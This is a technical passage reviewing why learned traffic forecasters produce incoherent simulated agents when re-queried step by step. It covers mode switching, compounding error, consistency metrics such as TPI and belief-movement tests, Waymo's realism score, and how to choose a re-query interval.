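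*Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) describes the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. A robot that draws a new sequence of actions at every step loses the consistency within each sequence and may oscillate between strategies. At the crossing, two draws agree half the time, but a robot with many ways to pick up a cup is less likely to draw the same one twice.

In MVTA, picking at random among the most likely paths gave more varied traffic, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can also lead to drift and physically unrealistic motion. MVTA therefore picks at random only at intervals, not at every step.

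### How the first move should settle the matter

The odds in this example stay at 50/50, but an exact forecaster's odds would change after the first step. If every driver who goes first accelerates at exactly 1 m/s² and every driver who yields brakes at exactly 2 m/s², B's speed after the first tenth of a second is either 10.1 or 9.8 m/s. That speed alone identifies the mode, so every later forecast should give that mode a probability of 100%.

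Real drivers vary, so one step is weaker evidence. Suppose the acceleration in each step varies around +1 or −2 m/s² with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5 m/s² (also invented). If the odds were even before a step with acceleration $a$, Bayes' rule changes them to

$$\frac{P(\text{goes first} \mid a)}{P(\text{yields} \mid a)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{3\,(a+0.5)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

One step at +1 m/s² raises the probability of "goes first" to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. The simulator can keep drawing a new mode at every query, because nearly every draw now gives the same mode. Over many rollouts, B goes first in half and yields in the other half, as it should.

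The formula also suggests how a forecaster can get stuck switching between the two behaviours. The exponent is zero when $a$ is −0.5 m/s², the average of their accelerations. A car that has spent a second switching between them has slowed at about this rate, so its overall motion doesn't indicate which behaviour it is following, and the forecaster keeps drawing from both.

A neural network may also give too little weight to the first move. After a tenth of a second, the two modes differ by 0.3 m/s in speed and only 1.5 cm in position. Recorded tracks contain small measurement errors, so the network may well learn to ignore differences of this size.

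### Near ties between the top modes

Always following the most likely mode removes the random draw, but agents can still reverse their plans. If "goes first" has a probability of 51% at one query and 49% at the next, B switches from accelerating to braking because of a two-point difference that may be noise.

*From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell, 2023) turned a forecaster called PGP into a planner for an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle always follows the path with the highest probability. PGP samples many routes along the lanes ahead, turns each into a path with some random variation, and groups similar paths into clusters. Each final path's probability depends on its cluster's rank. A slightly different set of samples can therefore reorder two clusters of similar size, even if the traffic has hardly changed.

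The researchers show one version of the planner making a left turn. Within 4 seconds, its forecasts switch back and forth between turning and going straight. This version received the intended route as an extra input but wasn't forced to follow it. The researchers' preferred version excludes lanes that leave the route, so it can't plan to go straight.

Excluding lanes wouldn't help at the crossing, where both modes follow the same lane. The left turn is also only one example, so it shows that such toggling happens but not how often.

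### A history too short to contain the decision

Suppose B slows from 12 to 10 m/s to let A through, and then holds 10 m/s. For the next 1.1 seconds, the forecaster's input still includes at least part of the slowing. After that, the input shows only a steady 10 m/s, as it would for a driver who had never slowed down. The odds that B lets A through are then the same as for that driver, and the next draw may reverse the decision.

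The forecaster lacks information about older motion. The chain rule requires it to use all of $y_{<t}$, but a 1.1-second window leaves out most of that history. Even with exact probabilities for what follows each window, any single second of the rollout could look right while the full 8 seconds contain reversals that real drivers don't make. Montali and colleagues describe driving as a process with a hidden state, of which the simulator has only observations. But a driver's hidden intention wouldn't cause this problem for a forecaster that received the full observed past. Its input would include the intention's effects on the car's motion so far, and no observer could be certain of the later effects.

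MVTA uses a longer history, which grows as the simulation proceeds. During training, its developers cut each 9.1-second recording into past and future at a random point, so that the model learns to handle histories of different lengths. They hoped the longer history would make the motion more stable, but they published no comparison with a fixed 1.1-second history, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

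Robotics researchers have found a related advantage in executing several actions from one forecast. According to *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025), the later actions draw on an implicitly longer context, which makes decisions more consistent. The first action is the most reactive because it uses the newest observations. A simulator that executes only the first 0.1 seconds of each forecast therefore keeps this reactivity but loses the extra context.

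### Why a few paths are not a distribution

The chain rule requires sampling from the exact distribution of the next step. A typical forecaster instead outputs about six paths, and its winner-takes-all training isn't designed to match that distribution. The training usually reduces the error over a whole path several seconds long, and by the end of the path that error is often a metre or more. An error of a few centimetres in the first tenth of a second hardly changes the total, but the simulator executes only that part of the path.

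A single path per mode also misrepresents timing. Suppose 5% of standing pedestrians start walking at some moment in the next 8 seconds (an invented figure). A forecaster could represent this with two modes, "keeps standing" at 95% and "walks" at 5%, which is accurate as a single forecast. What happens when a simulator re-queries it every tenth of a second depends on when the "walks" path begins to move:

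- If the path moves off at once, each of the 80 queries gives the pedestrian a 5% chance of setting off. The chance of doing so at some point in the rollout is $1 - 0.95^{80}$, or about 98%.
- If the path moves off after 4 seconds, the simulator never gets that far before it discards the forecast. Each new forecast again puts the start 4 seconds away, and the pedestrian stands still forever.

An exact forecaster would spread the start over the whole 8 seconds, so only a small fraction of its draws would include a step in the first tenth. Six paths are too few to represent that spread.

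The same thing can happen to a car waiting at the crossing. If each new plan has the car drive off a second from now, and is replaced before that second is up, the car never moves. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025), a robotics paper, lists jittering and idling as typical problems of replanning at every step. Drawing a new random plan each time can cause the jittering, and plans that always put off the start may be one cause of the idling.

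### Errors that come back as input

Even if the simulator chose modes perfectly, the executed motion would contain small errors, and each new forecast would start from them. The result is covariate shift, a gap between the recorded situations used in training and those that the model's own forecasts lead to.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed its effect on models that imitate an expert. They showed that errors compound, and that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the reasoning. Suppose the model picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and never recovers after its first mistake. If that mistake comes at step $t$, the model loses the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss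 is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step (an invented rate) and cannot recover from one, it loses an average of 3.2 steps in an 80-step rollout and 12.2 in a 160-step rollout, nearly four times as many. If it could recover from each mistake within one step, it would lose only 0.08 and 0.16 steps on average.

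$H$ is the number of decisions, so re-querying the forecaster every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5 gives it five times as many chances to make its first mistake in the same 8 seconds. The extra chances matter less if a mistake is also less likely in a shorter step.

Quadratic growth in error is the worst case. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that no better general bound exists for behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. But *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that behaviour cloning often works well in practice. In the easiest setting, the model can represent the expert exactly, and enough data can reduce its error to zero.

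The short derivation also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the model can never recover from an error. Human drivers vary, and they also drift within their lanes, so the recordings contain many small corrections. A simulated car can therefore recover from being 20 cm off the centre of its lane, but probably not from stopping halfway onto a pavement.

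In continuous control, however, errors can grow even faster than quadratically. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that a copy of a stable expert can be unstable if it executes only one action per query. For example, if a hypothetical model overcorrected slightly and made each error 5% larger at every step, an error of 1 cm would grow to about 50 cm after 80 steps.

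The same work shows that executing a fairly short sequence of actions per query can prevent this growth if disturbances die out by themselves while the sequence runs. Cars only partly meet this condition. For example, a car at 10 m/s whose heading is off by one degree drifts another 17 cm sideways each second until someone corrects the steering.

Yadav and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that drift matters for traffic forecasters. They trained the same network twice, once only on recorded histories and once also on histories it produced itself. They then let each version drive one car through scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with a new forecast every half second and all other traffic replayed. The two versions collided equally often for the first 1.5 seconds. After that, the version trained only on recordings did worse, and by 6 seconds its collision rate was 1.7 percentage points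 higher.

The delay is consistent with accumulating errors, because a model that was simply less accurate would do worse from the start. Yadav and colleagues also ran a separate rollout for each of the forecaster's modes, so the difference comes from drift and not from random switching between modes.

Drift probably doesn't fully explain why agents behave incoherently. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to the actions of learned robot policies and measured whether the errors grew or shrank. Neither continuing with the old sequence nor replanning consistently reduced them. Goyal concludes that compounding error alone doesn't explain the benefit of executing longer sequences. Other causes, such as changes of strategy between queries, may also contribute, though the experiment was on robots and its results may not apply to traffic.

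### Too much weight on recent motion

A forecaster can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing whatever an agent has just been doing. Rahmani and colleagues call this the copying shortcut. A model that generates motion step by step learns to repeat its previous step instead of producing meaningful changes.

When steps are short, this shortcut gives a tiny training error. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s covers about 2 cm less in each tenth of a second than in the one before, so a model that repeats the last step is wrong by only 2 cm in a movement of about a metre. In a simulation, however, a car that always repeats its last step never begins to brake. B would cross at a steady 10 m/s whether or not A was in the way. The successive forecasts for B would agree perfectly, so a developer who checked only for changes of plan would find nothing wrong.

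*MotionLM* names a subtler risk called self-delusion. Recorded drivers react to things that the data don't contain, such as a pedestrian whom the sensors missed. A model trained on these recordings learns that a car that has begun to brake often continues to do so. If a simulated car happens to brake slightly, its next forecast treats the braking as a sign of a hazard, and the car brakes harder for a pedestrian who doesn't exist. This is the same updating on the first move that keeps an agent to its plan, so a developer can't simply train it away. It may even give the right amount of braking across many rollouts, but it makes individual ones hard to explain. (It has further consequences when an agent's first move implies something about what the vehicle under test will do.)

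### The cost of executing more of each forecast

Most of these problems shrink if the simulator executes a longer part of each forecast, because there are then fewer draws and fewer near ties. But when the interval between forecasts is long, a marginal forecaster, which draws each agent's trajectory independently, again causes crashes and stalls.

Suppose A and B are both 30 m from the crossing point at 10 m/s, and the forecast sampled for each has it going first. If the next query comes after half a second, each car has 24.9 m left and is travelling at 10.5 m/s. Either can still stop in time with ordinary braking, at 2.2 m/s². If the next query comes after 2 seconds, each has 8 m left at 12 m/s and would have to brake at 9 m/s², about the limit for a car on a dry road. The second forecast may correctly predict that B yields, but B would then barely be able to stop in time.

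A joint forecaster avoids this conflict, but its agents still respond late if the vehicle under test does something the forecast didn't include. The best interval therefore depends on the forecaster, and developers have to find it by measurement.

### Separating the causes

Different causes can produce the same rollout, and one can set off another. Random re-drawing, for example, leaves a jittery history unlike any in the training data, which then makes the next forecast less accurate. A few simple checks follow from the mechanisms:

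| Suspected cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Random re-drawing | Repeat a query with identical input and see whether the chosen mode changes |
| Near ties | Record the top two probabilities at each reversal and see how close they were |
| Short history | Run the forecaster along a recorded drive in which the driver slowed early, and see whether the odds drift back once the slowing has left the input |
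| Wrong timing in the modes | Compare how often waiting cars and standing pedestrians set off in the simulation and in the recordings |
| The forecaster's own errors | Replace the simulated history with a recorded one from a similar situation and see whether the reversals stop |
| Copying | Put a stopped car in the agent's path and see whether it starts to brake |
| Long interval | Shorten the interval and see whether conflicts between agents become rarer |

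## Measuring consistency and choosing how often to re-query

A shorter re-query interval lets simulated cars respond sooner but gives them more chances to change their plans for no reason. To choose an interval, a developer has to measure both effects. The developer must also separate unjustified changes from justified ones, because a forecast should change when another driver does something new.

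### Distance between successive forecasts

Two forecasts made a short time apart mostly cover the same future moments. Let $\hat y_{u|t}$ stand for the position that a forecast made at step $t$ gives for step $u$. If each forecast covers $T$ steps and the second comes $s$ steps after the first, they overlap in $T-s$ steps. Their average distance over the overlap is

$$D = \frac{1}{T-s}\sum_{u=t+s+1}^{t+T}\left\lVert \hat y_{u|t}-\hat y_{u|t+s}\right\rVert$$

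*Bootstrap Motion Forecasting With Self-Consistent Constraints* (2022) builds a training constraint on this overlap. A simpler measure uses only the last moment that both forecasts cover:

$$\text{TPI} = \left\lVert \hat y_{t+T|t}-\hat y_{t+T|t+1}\right\rVert$$

Hallgarten and colleagues call this temporal plan instability (TPI). *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) uses the same distance under the name absolute consistency error.

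Suppose again that B approaches the crossing at 10 m/s, accelerating at 1 m/s² if it goes first and braking at 2 m/s² if it yields. When a 3-second forecast switches between these modes, its endpoint jumps by 13.5 m and its average position shifts by 4.5 m. The position at 0.1 seconds, which may be as far as the simulator executes the forecast, shifts by only 1.5 cm. The endpoint is therefore the best place to detect a change of mode, but the size of its jump is a poor measure of how much the switch affects the simulated car's position before the next query.

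Hallgarten and colleagues measured TPI at intersections, using the forecaster PGP as a planner:

| Planner | TPI |
|---|---|
| Rule-based driver (IDM with a lane-change rule) | 0.58 m |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner with a single path | 1.51 m |
| PGP, restricted to lanes on the route | 2.80 m |
| PGP | 3.65 m |

They attribute PGP's high value to switching between routes and between speeds. Restricting PGP to the route closed less than a third of its gap to the rule-based driver, so most of the instability probably came from speed, as it would at the crossing.

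However, an average of 3.65 m doesn't show how often the planner reversed a decision. These plans are 8 seconds long, so a change of less than 0.5 m/s in average speed moves the endpoint that far. Many small adjustments and a few complete reversals can give the same average, so a developer should look at the whole distribution of jumps.

A low value does not prove quality either. The rule-based driver's plans were 4.89 m from the human path on average, compared with 2.48 m for PGP's.

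*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) divides the endpoint distance by the agent's current speed so that fast cars don't dominate the average. This gives slow agents a lot of weight. A 1 m shift in the forecast endpoint of a pedestrian moving at 0.1 m/s counts as much as a 100 m shift for a car moving at 10 m/s.

When a forecast has several modes, the tester also has to decide which paths to compare. Suppose B's two paths stay the same, but the probability of "goes first" falls from 51% to 49%. Comparing the most likely path in each forecast gives a distance of 13.5 m, whereas matching each path to its nearest counterpart gives zero. *Bootstrap Motion Forecasting With Self-Consistent Constraints* matches the paths before comparing them, which makes sense in training. But in a simulator that always follows the most likely mode, B switches from accelerating to braking,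 so 13.5 m is the relevant distance.

### Who passes first

For two cars, A and B, whose paths cross, the most important property of a forecast is which one passes first. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) tracks this order from one forecast to the next by adding up how far the line from B to A turns over the course of each forecast. At the crossing, the line turns counterclockwise if A goes first and clockwise if B does. Every forecast scene therefore falls into one of two classes, even if its predicted positions are inaccurate.

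They searched nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, for pairs of cars that started on separate paths and reached a shared one within 6 seconds of each other. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs qualified, 41 of them in the test set. They stopped scoring each pair once only one order of arrival was still possible. To find that moment, they simulated one car accelerating and the other braking, within comfortable limits, then swapped the roles, and checked each simulation for a collision.

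Hugenholtz and colleagues call the forecasts for a pair consistent if the order in the most likely scene changes at most once. They allow one change so that a forecaster can correct a mistake. In one example, AgentFormer's forecasts were inconsistent because the predicted order changed twice, from right to wrong after six frames and back to right two frames later.

| Forecaster | Right order, all moments | Right from the start | Wrong at the last moment | Consistent |
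|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 56.1% | 9.8% | 92.7% |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 78.0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Rules, with the true routes given | 86.0% | 73.2% | 0% | 97.6% |

AgentFormer's forecasts were inconsistent for only 3 of the 41 pairs, but the test offered few chances to detect inconsistency. The frames were half a second apart, so a reversal lasting a tenth of a second could go unnoticed, and most pairs had only a few frames before the order was settled. A forecaster that picked the order at random in each frame would count as consistent 75% of the time over three frames, but only 1% over eleven. Consistency rates are therefore not comparable between recordings with different lengths or re-query intervals.

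The forecaster's input also always came from recordings. When AgentFormer reversed its forecast, the cars still moved as recorded, so the next forecast started from sensible motion. In a simulator, the reversal would have changed the cars' speeds.

AgentFormer's predictions may be consistent partly because they lack variety. At 70% of the moments scored, either car could still have gone first, but the model's five predicted scenes didn't include both orders. Hugenholtz and colleagues call this mode collapse and point out that it does little harm when the missing order is unlikely. In simulated traffic, however, it could mean that the same car yields in every rollout.

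A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still predict poorly. Hugenholtz and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance of another forecaster, Categorical Traffic Transformer. In their tests it was 100% consistent, but its predicted modes were all identical, some predictions were missing, and it forecast the right order only 49% of the time.

### How much the odds should change

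The limit of one change is also arbitrary. If A slows to let B through, speeds up, and then stops for a pedestrian, a good forecaster should change its forecast each time. A developer needs a standard for how much change new observations justify.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive such a standard for people's beliefs, and the mathematics applies to any probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the forecast probability, at query $t$, that B goes first. Suppose that it is calibrated in a strong sense: it equals the true chance given everything observed so far. News can raise or lower it, but on average the next value equals the present one. If the forecaster could expect a rise, it should already have raised the probability. In symbols, $E[p_{t+1}\mid\text{past}]=p_t$, which implies

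$$E\left[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_{t+1}^2\right]-E\left[p_t^2\right]$$

When these terms are added up over all queries, everything cancels except the first and last. At the end, one car has gone first, so $p_T$ is either 0 or 1. Then $p_T^2=p_T$, and its expected value is $p_0$. The expected sum of squared changes is therefore

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0-p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

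This is 0.25 if the odds are even at the start, and 0.09 if B starts with a 90% chance of going first.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin comes up tails, the chance falls to zero, and the squared change is 1/16. If it comes up heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, so the squared changes add up to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

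The expected sum doesn't depend on the number of queries, so the test is useful for comparing query intervals. A forecaster queried every tenth of a second should show the same total movement, on average, as one queried every half second.

Here are three invented sequences for the crossing, all starting at even odds and ending with B going first:

| Sequence | Odds that B goes first (%) | Sum of squared changes |
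|---|---|---|
| One decisive event | 50, 100 | 0.25 |
| Gradual | 50, 60, 70, 85, 95, 100 | 0.055 |
| Flickering | 50, 70, 40, 70, 40, 70, 40, 70, 100 | 0.67 |

The flickering sequence has 2.7 times the expected movement. If the simulator had made only every second query, most of the flicker would not have been measured, because the odds would have been 50, 40, 40, 40 and 100, with a sum of 0.37.

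One such sequence doesn't prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated, because a calibrated one can also have a large sum by chance. If the predicted probability that A goes second rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and then 85%, and A then goes first, the sum is 0.77. Augenblick and Rabin show that a calibrated forecaster starting at even odds has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69 in a single sequence, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. If the forecast swung by 30 points at every query, the sum would pass 2.69 after about 30 queries, or 3 seconds at 0.1-second intervals.

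Averaging over many encounters is better. The tester subtracts the expected sum from the actual sum for each encounter, then checks whether the mean difference is close to zero. If an encounter ends with the order still open, the expected sum is $p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)$, the reduction in uncertainty so far. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this version only if the movements in the whole dataset add up to at least 3, which takes about a dozen encounters starting at even odds. A developer would want far more encounters to detect a moderate excess.

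The test also works on computer forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin found that an algorithm's live odds for baseball games moved slightly too little, while human forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events moved about 20% too much.

A forecaster's probabilities can move too much when it doesn't use older observations. People who give too little weight to what they already know similarly change their minds more than the evidence justifies and end up less certain. A forecaster that receives only 1.1 seconds of history can have this problem even if each forecast is right for that history. Too little movement suggests that the forecaster responds too weakly to new observations, as one that merely continues recent motion would.

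A developer can run the test on recordings, where real drivers decide who goes first, and again on rollouts, where the forecaster's own output determines the order. If the forecaster passes on recordings but fails in rollouts, this suggests a problem that arises in the closed loop, such as drift into unfamiliar situations.

A forecaster can pass the test even though B keeps switching between accelerating and braking. This happens if the forecaster gives even odds at every query, so the odds never move, and the simulator draws a new mode each time. The tester therefore has to count reversals in the modes that the simulator executes too. The test also can't detect an unjustified move that starts at exactly 50%. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of beliefs that always rise from 50% to 75%, which are clearly wrong but pass. Random, independent errors of about 2 percentage points in each forecast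 would add 0.064 to the movement over 80 queries, a quarter of the total expected at even odds.

The limit also applies only to probabilities, not positions, so no value of TPI is too high in itself. For an expected position, the squared changes should on average add up to the reduction in variance. If B is equally likely to be 21 m or 34.5 m along its path in 3 seconds, the variance is about 46 m². Learning which it is moves the expected position by 6.75 m, a large but justified jump.

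### Waymo's realism score and the 2023 re-query test

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated traffic by how well it matches the recordings. It has no separate measure of consistency, but Montali and colleagues used its score to test the effect of the re-query interval. In their 2023 version, the score works as follows:

1. The entrant submits 32 rollouts of each recorded scene.
2. The scoring program measures nine properties of each agent, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and road departures.
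3. For each property, it builds a histogram of the values in the 32 rollouts and looks up how likely the recorded value is under that histogram.
4. It averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1.
5. It takes a weighted average of the nine results, with collisions and road departures counting double.

Simply copying the recording 32 times scores 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum.

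They ran an ordinary forecaster, Wayformer, with two re-query intervals. In both cases, every agent always followed its most likely path:

| Measure | Query every 0.5 s (2 Hz) | Query every 0.1 s (10 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.575 | 0.338 |
| Collision likelihood | 0.870 | 0.449 |
| Road-departure likelihood | 0.866 | 0.305 |
| Speed likelihood | 0.331 | 0.202 |
| Acceleration likelihood | 0.098 | 0.144 |
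| Average distance from the recording | 2.50 m | 6.82 m |

Wayformer's overall score fell gradually as the query rate rose from one a second to two and then to ten, with the last increase cutting it by 41%. Cars that kept their initial speed and heading scored 0.287 overall. Their score for road departures was 0.455, better than Wayformer's at 10 Hz.

The agents always took the top mode, so random sampling can't explain this result. The 10 Hz version that sampled its paths at random scored higher, at 0.421, and had a better collision likelihood, at 0.635. Near ties between modes, poor accuracy in the first tenth of a second, and accumulating errors are all possible causes, and the test doesn't separate them.

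MVTA, which trained on its own rollouts, scored 0.636 when queried every 0.1 seconds, so the ablation does not show that querying this often is always harmful. The ablation is a 2023 result for one forecaster trained in open loop, and a developer with a newer model should repeat it instead of adopting 2 Hz as a rule.

#### What the score hides

The score treats time steps as independent. Its histogram for speed or acceleration doesn't record when each value occurred in the rollout, so a simulated driver doesn't lose points for braking a second later than the recorded one. Montali and colleagues chose this to allow more flexibility in behaviour, but it also discards the order of events.

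Suppose that in one simulator, B accelerates at 1 m/s² in 16 of the rollouts and brakes at 2 m/s² in the other 16, throughout each rollout. In a second simulator, B switches at random between the same two accelerations every tenth of a second. Both acceleration histograms contain about half of each value, so both simulators get the same acceleration likelihood, although only the first has drivers who keep to a decision. The speed histograms do differ, because the switching cars all end up at similar speeds. The score can therefore detect reversals only indirectly, through their effects on speed, collisions and road departures. In the Wayformer test, the acceleration likelihood rose at 10 Hz while the overall score fell sharply.

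Slow reactions also lower this score only slightly. Entrants simulated the autonomous vehicle with their own model, so their traffic never had to react to an unfamiliar driving system behaving unexpectedly. The challenge rules require agents to observe the scene again every 0.1 seconds, but the Wayformer version that re-queried less often scored higher.

Scores are comparable only within one version of the benchmark. In December 2023, Waymo changed how it calculates the likelihoods of collisions and road departures, and most scores rose although the traffic was the same. The figures above come from the revised version.

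### The cost of waiting

Between queries, a simulated car follows its last forecast regardless of what happens in front of it. At 15 m/s, it travels 1.5 m between queries if they are 0.1 seconds apart, and 30 m if they are 2 seconds apart.

This delay comes on top of the human reaction time of about half a second, which a forecaster trained on recordings learns to imitate. If something happens just after a query, the simulated driver's response starts only after the rest of the interval and the half second have passed. The table adds the 18.75 m that a car needs to stop from 15 m/s with firm braking at 6 m/s²:

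| Re-query interval | Travelled before the next query | Travelled before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 9 m | 28 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 15 m | 34 m |
| 1 s | 15 m | 22.5 m | 41 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 37.5 m | 56 m |

Suppose the vehicle under test pulls out and stops 45 m ahead of a simulated car. The car stops in time with any re-query interval up to 1 second. With a 2-second interval it may crash, depending only on when the manoeuvre happens relative to the query. The wait for the next query is at most the full interval, and half of it on average. As the interval grows, the traffic behaves more like log replay, with the same rear-end collisions.

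### Does consistency matter to a planner?

Researchers disagree about how much consistency matters when an autonomous vehicle uses forecasts to plan its own path. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance. They ran each of eight forecasters through 50 scenarios in SUMMIT, a simulator with responsive traffic, and combined safety, speed and comfort into one performance score. They measured consistency by comparing the overlapping parts of forecasts made one frame apart.

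Tran and colleagues tested two planners, one that treats the forecasts as certain and keeps no memory between time steps, and one that accounts for uncertainty. The link was weak for both. Computing time mattered much more when the planner had to work in real time. A constant-velocity forecaster that took 1 millisecond scored 0.753, while one that searched for similar past trajectories and took 224 milliseconds scored 0.526.

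Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency mattered a great deal for one of the two types of planner they tested. They ran six learned forecasters and some simple kinematic ones in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, making a new forecast every 0.1 seconds. One planner considers only the most likely path of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several modes and keeps its first moves the same for all of them.

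| Forecaster | Inconsistency (speed-adjusted) | Score, top mode only | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.61 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 2.82 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 3.18 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 2.70 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 5.46 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 6.13 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Kinematic | 1.04–1.08 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The two inconsistent Autobot models scored about 0.10 below the average of the other learned forecasters with the top-mode planner, but only about 0.04 below it with the contingency planner. The kinematic forecasters were the most consistent but by far the least accurate on recorded data. They tied for the best score when paired with the top-mode planner and came last when paired with the contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues also show an example in which the top-mode planner drives jerkily because the forecast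 jumps between behaviours.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on the two Autobot models. They were also the least accurate learned forecasters and gave the recorded paths the lowest probability, so inconsistency may not have caused their low scores. They also didn't collide unusually often. With the top-mode planner, both had at-fault collisions in 14% of scenes, the same as Wayformer and fewer than MTR-Mini.

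The weak correlation in the earlier study is not strong evidence of no effect, because with eight forecasters a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Four of the eight also predict only a single path, so they can't switch between modes, the kind of inconsistency that seems to cause the problems in the later study. The choice of planner can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, since Tran and colleagues' simpler planner also treats its forecasts as certain.

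A direct experiment would change only the consistency. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a vehicle's own plans, keeping the planner's design fixed and varying only how it used its earlier plans. Measured against recorded traffic, the average collision rate over plans of up to 6 seconds was 0.92% with no memory. It rose to 1.01% when the planner reused old plans indiscriminately, and fell to 0.76% when it reused only those that still fitted the current situation and route command.

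The dispute remains unsettled for simulated traffic because both studies use forecasts only as input to a planner, which can smooth out a brief reversal or prepare for both outcomes. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, the other cars replay their recordings, so a forecast that B will suddenly speed up has no effect on B. When the forecaster drives B, B actually makes the reversal, and that motion becomes part of the input to the next forecast. Inconsistency could therefore do more damage in simulated traffic than either study found.

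The studies also measure how well the autonomous vehicle drives rather than how realistic the traffic is. For example, the constant-velocity forecaster worked well for the simplest planners, but simulated cars driven by it would never yield.

### Choosing the interval

The re-query interval has to be short enough for the traffic to respond in time. Among the intervals that meet this condition, the best is the one whose traffic most resembles the recordings. A developer can find it in the following way:

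1. Set an upper limit from the most demanding event in the test. If a simulated car at 15 m/s must be able to stop within 45 m, subtracting the 18.75 m for braking leaves 26.25 m, or 1.75 seconds of travel. Half a second of this is human delay, so the interval can be at most 1.25 seconds.
2. Choose several intervals below the limit, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second. Keep the forecaster, the scenes and the way of choosing modes the same for all of them.
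3. Run the forecaster along recorded drives at each interval and apply the $p(1-p)$ test to pairs of cars whose paths cross. Also count how often the predicted order changes, which gives a baseline for the rollouts.
4. Run many rollouts at each interval. Count the changes of order per encounter, not per query, along with crashes, stalls and road departures. Compare speeds and the number of switches between braking and accelerating with those of real drivers.
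5. Make the vehicle under test do things that are not in the recordings, such as braking hard or pulling out, at different moments between queries. Measure how long the simulated drivers take to respond, and compare this with real drivers in similar situations.
6. Discard intervals with late responses, then choose the one whose traffic is closest to the recordings. If two are about equally good, take the shorter one, since future versions of the driving software may behave in ways that the test didn't include.
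7. Confirm the choice on scenes that played no part in it, and repeat the procedure whenever the forecaster or the way of choosing modes changes.

The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| | Switches between braking and accelerating, per encounter | Crashes and stalls | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.3 | 0% | 0.80 s |
| 0.1 s interval | 4.1 | 12% | 0.85 s |
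| 0.2 s interval | 1.9 | 5% | 0.90 s |
| 0.5 s interval | 0.5 | 1% | 1.05 s |
| 1 s interval | 0.3 | 4% | 1.30 s |

Here the developer should choose 0.5 seconds. The 1-second interval gives steadier driving, but the cars respond to conflicts too late, so crashes become more common again. Even at 0.5 seconds, the simulated drivers respond a quarter of a second later than real ones, which matters in tests of emergency braking. If no interval gives both steady driving and a quick enough response, the developer has to change the forecaster or the way the simulator uses its forecasts.

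## Making agents keep to a plan while still reacting

Some fixes for incoherent traffic need only a few lines of simulator code, while others require a different kind of model. These fixes address different causes, so a fix that helps one forecaster may have no effect on another.

### Refining the old plan instead of replacing it

An ordinary re-query discards the old forecast and starts from nothing. SceneDiffuser, the diffusion model by Jiang and colleagues at Waymo, revises the old forecast instead. An ordinary diffusion forecast takes several noise-removing passes through the network, 16 in this case. SceneDiffuser spreads the passes over simulated time, which its developers call amortised diffusion:

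1. Generate a complete 8-second forecast for all agents in the usual way, with 16 passes.
2. Add noise to this forecast, very little to the next tenth of a second and more to each later moment. The last moment becomes pure noise.
3. Run the network once to remove noise from the whole forecast.
4. Move the agents along the first tenth of a second and add this motion to the history.
5. Shift the forecast window forward by a tenth of a second, so that a new moment enters at the far end, and go back to step 2.

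The noise level $t$ rises evenly from 0 at the present to 1 at 8 seconds ahead. If $x$ is the old plan and $\epsilon$ is random noise, both in the model's normalized units, the network receives

$$z = \cos\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right)x + \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right)\epsilon$$

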